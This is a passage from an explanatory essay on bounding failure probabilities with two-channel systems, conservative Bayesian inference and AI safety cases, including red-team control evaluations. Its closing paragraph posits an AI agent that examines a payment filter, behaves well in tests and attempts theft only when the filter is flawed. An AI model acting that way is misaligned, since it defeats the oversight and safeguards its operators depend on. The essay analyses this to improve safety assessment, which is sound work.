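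Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let p be the probability that A fails on a given demand, and let q be the probability that B is *imperfect*, meaning that it has a fault that would ever make it fail. Leaving aside hardware breakdowns, the system is safe whenever A works or B is perfect. Now assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails every time A does. Then:

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p × q

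If tests show that A fails on at most one demand in 10,000, and B has a one-in-1,000 chance of being imperfect, the system's probability of failure is at most 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷. By the rule of three, testing A takes about 30,000 demands without a failure, while testing the whole system to 10⁻⁷ would take 30 million.

Multiplying two failure probabilities requires the failures to be independent, which Knight and Leveson's experiment showed we can't assume for two programs. Some inputs are hard for every programmer to handle, so if one program fails, the other is more likely to fail too. But whether channel B is perfect doesn't vary from one demand to the next. So if we already know p (the probability that channel A fails on a demand) and q (the probability that B has a fault), learning that A has failed on this demand doesn't change q.

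In practice nobody knows p and q exactly, and Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, take up the problem that an assessor's doubts about the two may be linked. If A fails in testing because its designers misread a requirement, B's designers may have misread it too. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a probability C that something shared has defeated both channels:

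P(system fails) ≤ C + p × q

They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value for C, in line with British practice, where assessors commonly reject any claim below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. The bound in our example then rises from 10⁻⁷ to just over 10⁻⁵. Almost all of that comes from C, so a better proof about B would barely lower the bound.

Such a shared flaw stopped two engines of an Airbus A340 over Europe in 2005, although there was plenty of fuel on board. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one judged healthier was in charge, but a fault kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device could detect low fuel, but another computer discarded its warning unless both fuel computers had failed. The designers had misjudged what counts as a healthy computer, and that mistake disabled the backup too.

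Another version avoids C by using confidence levels, with the rule "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% sure that p is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% sure that q is below 10⁻⁴ can be 85% sure that the product is below 10⁻⁸. This holds however the doubts are linked, but the assessor makes no claim about the product in the remaining 15%.

The least well-supported number in these calculations is q. Littlewood and Rushby consider values from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ credible, but admit that nobody had experience of assessing them. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* uses the record of earlier products as evidence. To support a q of 10⁻³ at 95% confidence from such a record alone, an engineer would need about 3,000 comparable verified systems, all faultless. Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified prototypes and found bugs outside the proofs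 in all three. Those were research systems and much more complicated than a shutdown circuit, but for now a q of 10⁻³ rests mostly on expert judgement.

### Assuming the worst prior

Bayesian calculations have a similar weakness, because the answer depends on a complete prior distribution that no engineer really has. *Conservative Bayesian inference*, which Littlewood, Strigini, Povyakalo and others developed, requires only a belief the engineer can defend. It then uses whichever prior compatible with that belief gives the worst result.

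Suppose an engineer has proved a program correct and is 90% sure that it has no faults. It then passes 1,000 realistic tests. The engineer has no idea how often it would fail if it did have a fault, so call that rate r. After the tests, the chance that the next run fails is:

0.1 × r × (1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁰ ÷ [0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁰]

If the failure rate r were much larger than one in 1,000, the tests would probably have exposed the fault, and if it were much smaller, the fault would rarely cause a failure. The worst value is therefore close to one in 1,000, which gives a failure probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁵. Spreading the remaining 10% probability over different failure rates cannot give a higher figure.

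This bound needs both the tests and the engineer's belief in the proof. Without the tests, the 10% doubt could all be about a program that fails every time. Without the belief, even 1,000 passes would look like luck under some priors, and there would be no useful bound. The bound also depends strongly on the belief, rising to about 3 × 10⁻⁴ if the engineer is only 50% sure of the proof and falling to about 4 × 10⁻⁶ at 99%. So although the method protects against an overconfident choice of prior, the bound will be too low if the engineer is overconfident about the proof. The method also needs the 1,000 tests to resemble real use.

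### Mixed evidence about AI

Researchers have begun to combine proofs, tests and judgement in safety cases for AI. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl and colleagues consider an AI research assistant that might sabotage its employer's work. Developers would train it through debates in which AI systems point out flaws in each other's answers. The argument rests on four claims: that the assistant has become good at debating, that good debaters are mostly honest, that it stays honest in use, and that the work can tolerate occasional errors. Theorems about idealised debates bear mainly on the second claim. Experiments can support the first, and the others need monitoring and judgement. If each claim independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four held would be about 66%. Even if theorems made the second claim certain, that would rise only to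 about 73%.

*A sketch of an AI control safety case*, by Korbak and colleagues in the same year, relies more on testing. A red team builds versions of a model that try to steal data, and the developers measure how often their safeguards stop these attempts. The developers then have to argue that the red team tried hard enough and that the safeguards will work as well in real use.

Putting a single number on such a case is hard. Barrett and colleagues tried it in 2025 for an argument that a model can't help much with cyberattacks, using a panel of language models instead of human experts to estimate the probability of each basic claim. They found the numbers hard to justify, though the exercise helped improve the argument. Similar models may also make the same mistakes, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that an estimate is right.

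The two-channel rule could understate the risk from a capable AI agent, because the agent's behavior may depend on whether the safeguard is flawed. Suppose that an agent attempts a forbidden payment in one task out of 10,000, and that a small verified program that blocks such payments has a one-in-1,000 chance of being imperfect. If "A fails" (the agent attempts the payment) and "B is imperfect" (the payment filter is flawed) were independent, the rule would give a bound of 10⁻⁷. A reactor's main shutdown system has no information about faults in the backup, but a capable agent might examine the filter and attempt the theft only if it finds a flaw. In the worst case, the agent behaves perfectly in every test with a sound filter and always steals when the filter is flawed. The bound is then 10⁻³, and no number of clean tests with a sound filter would lower it.
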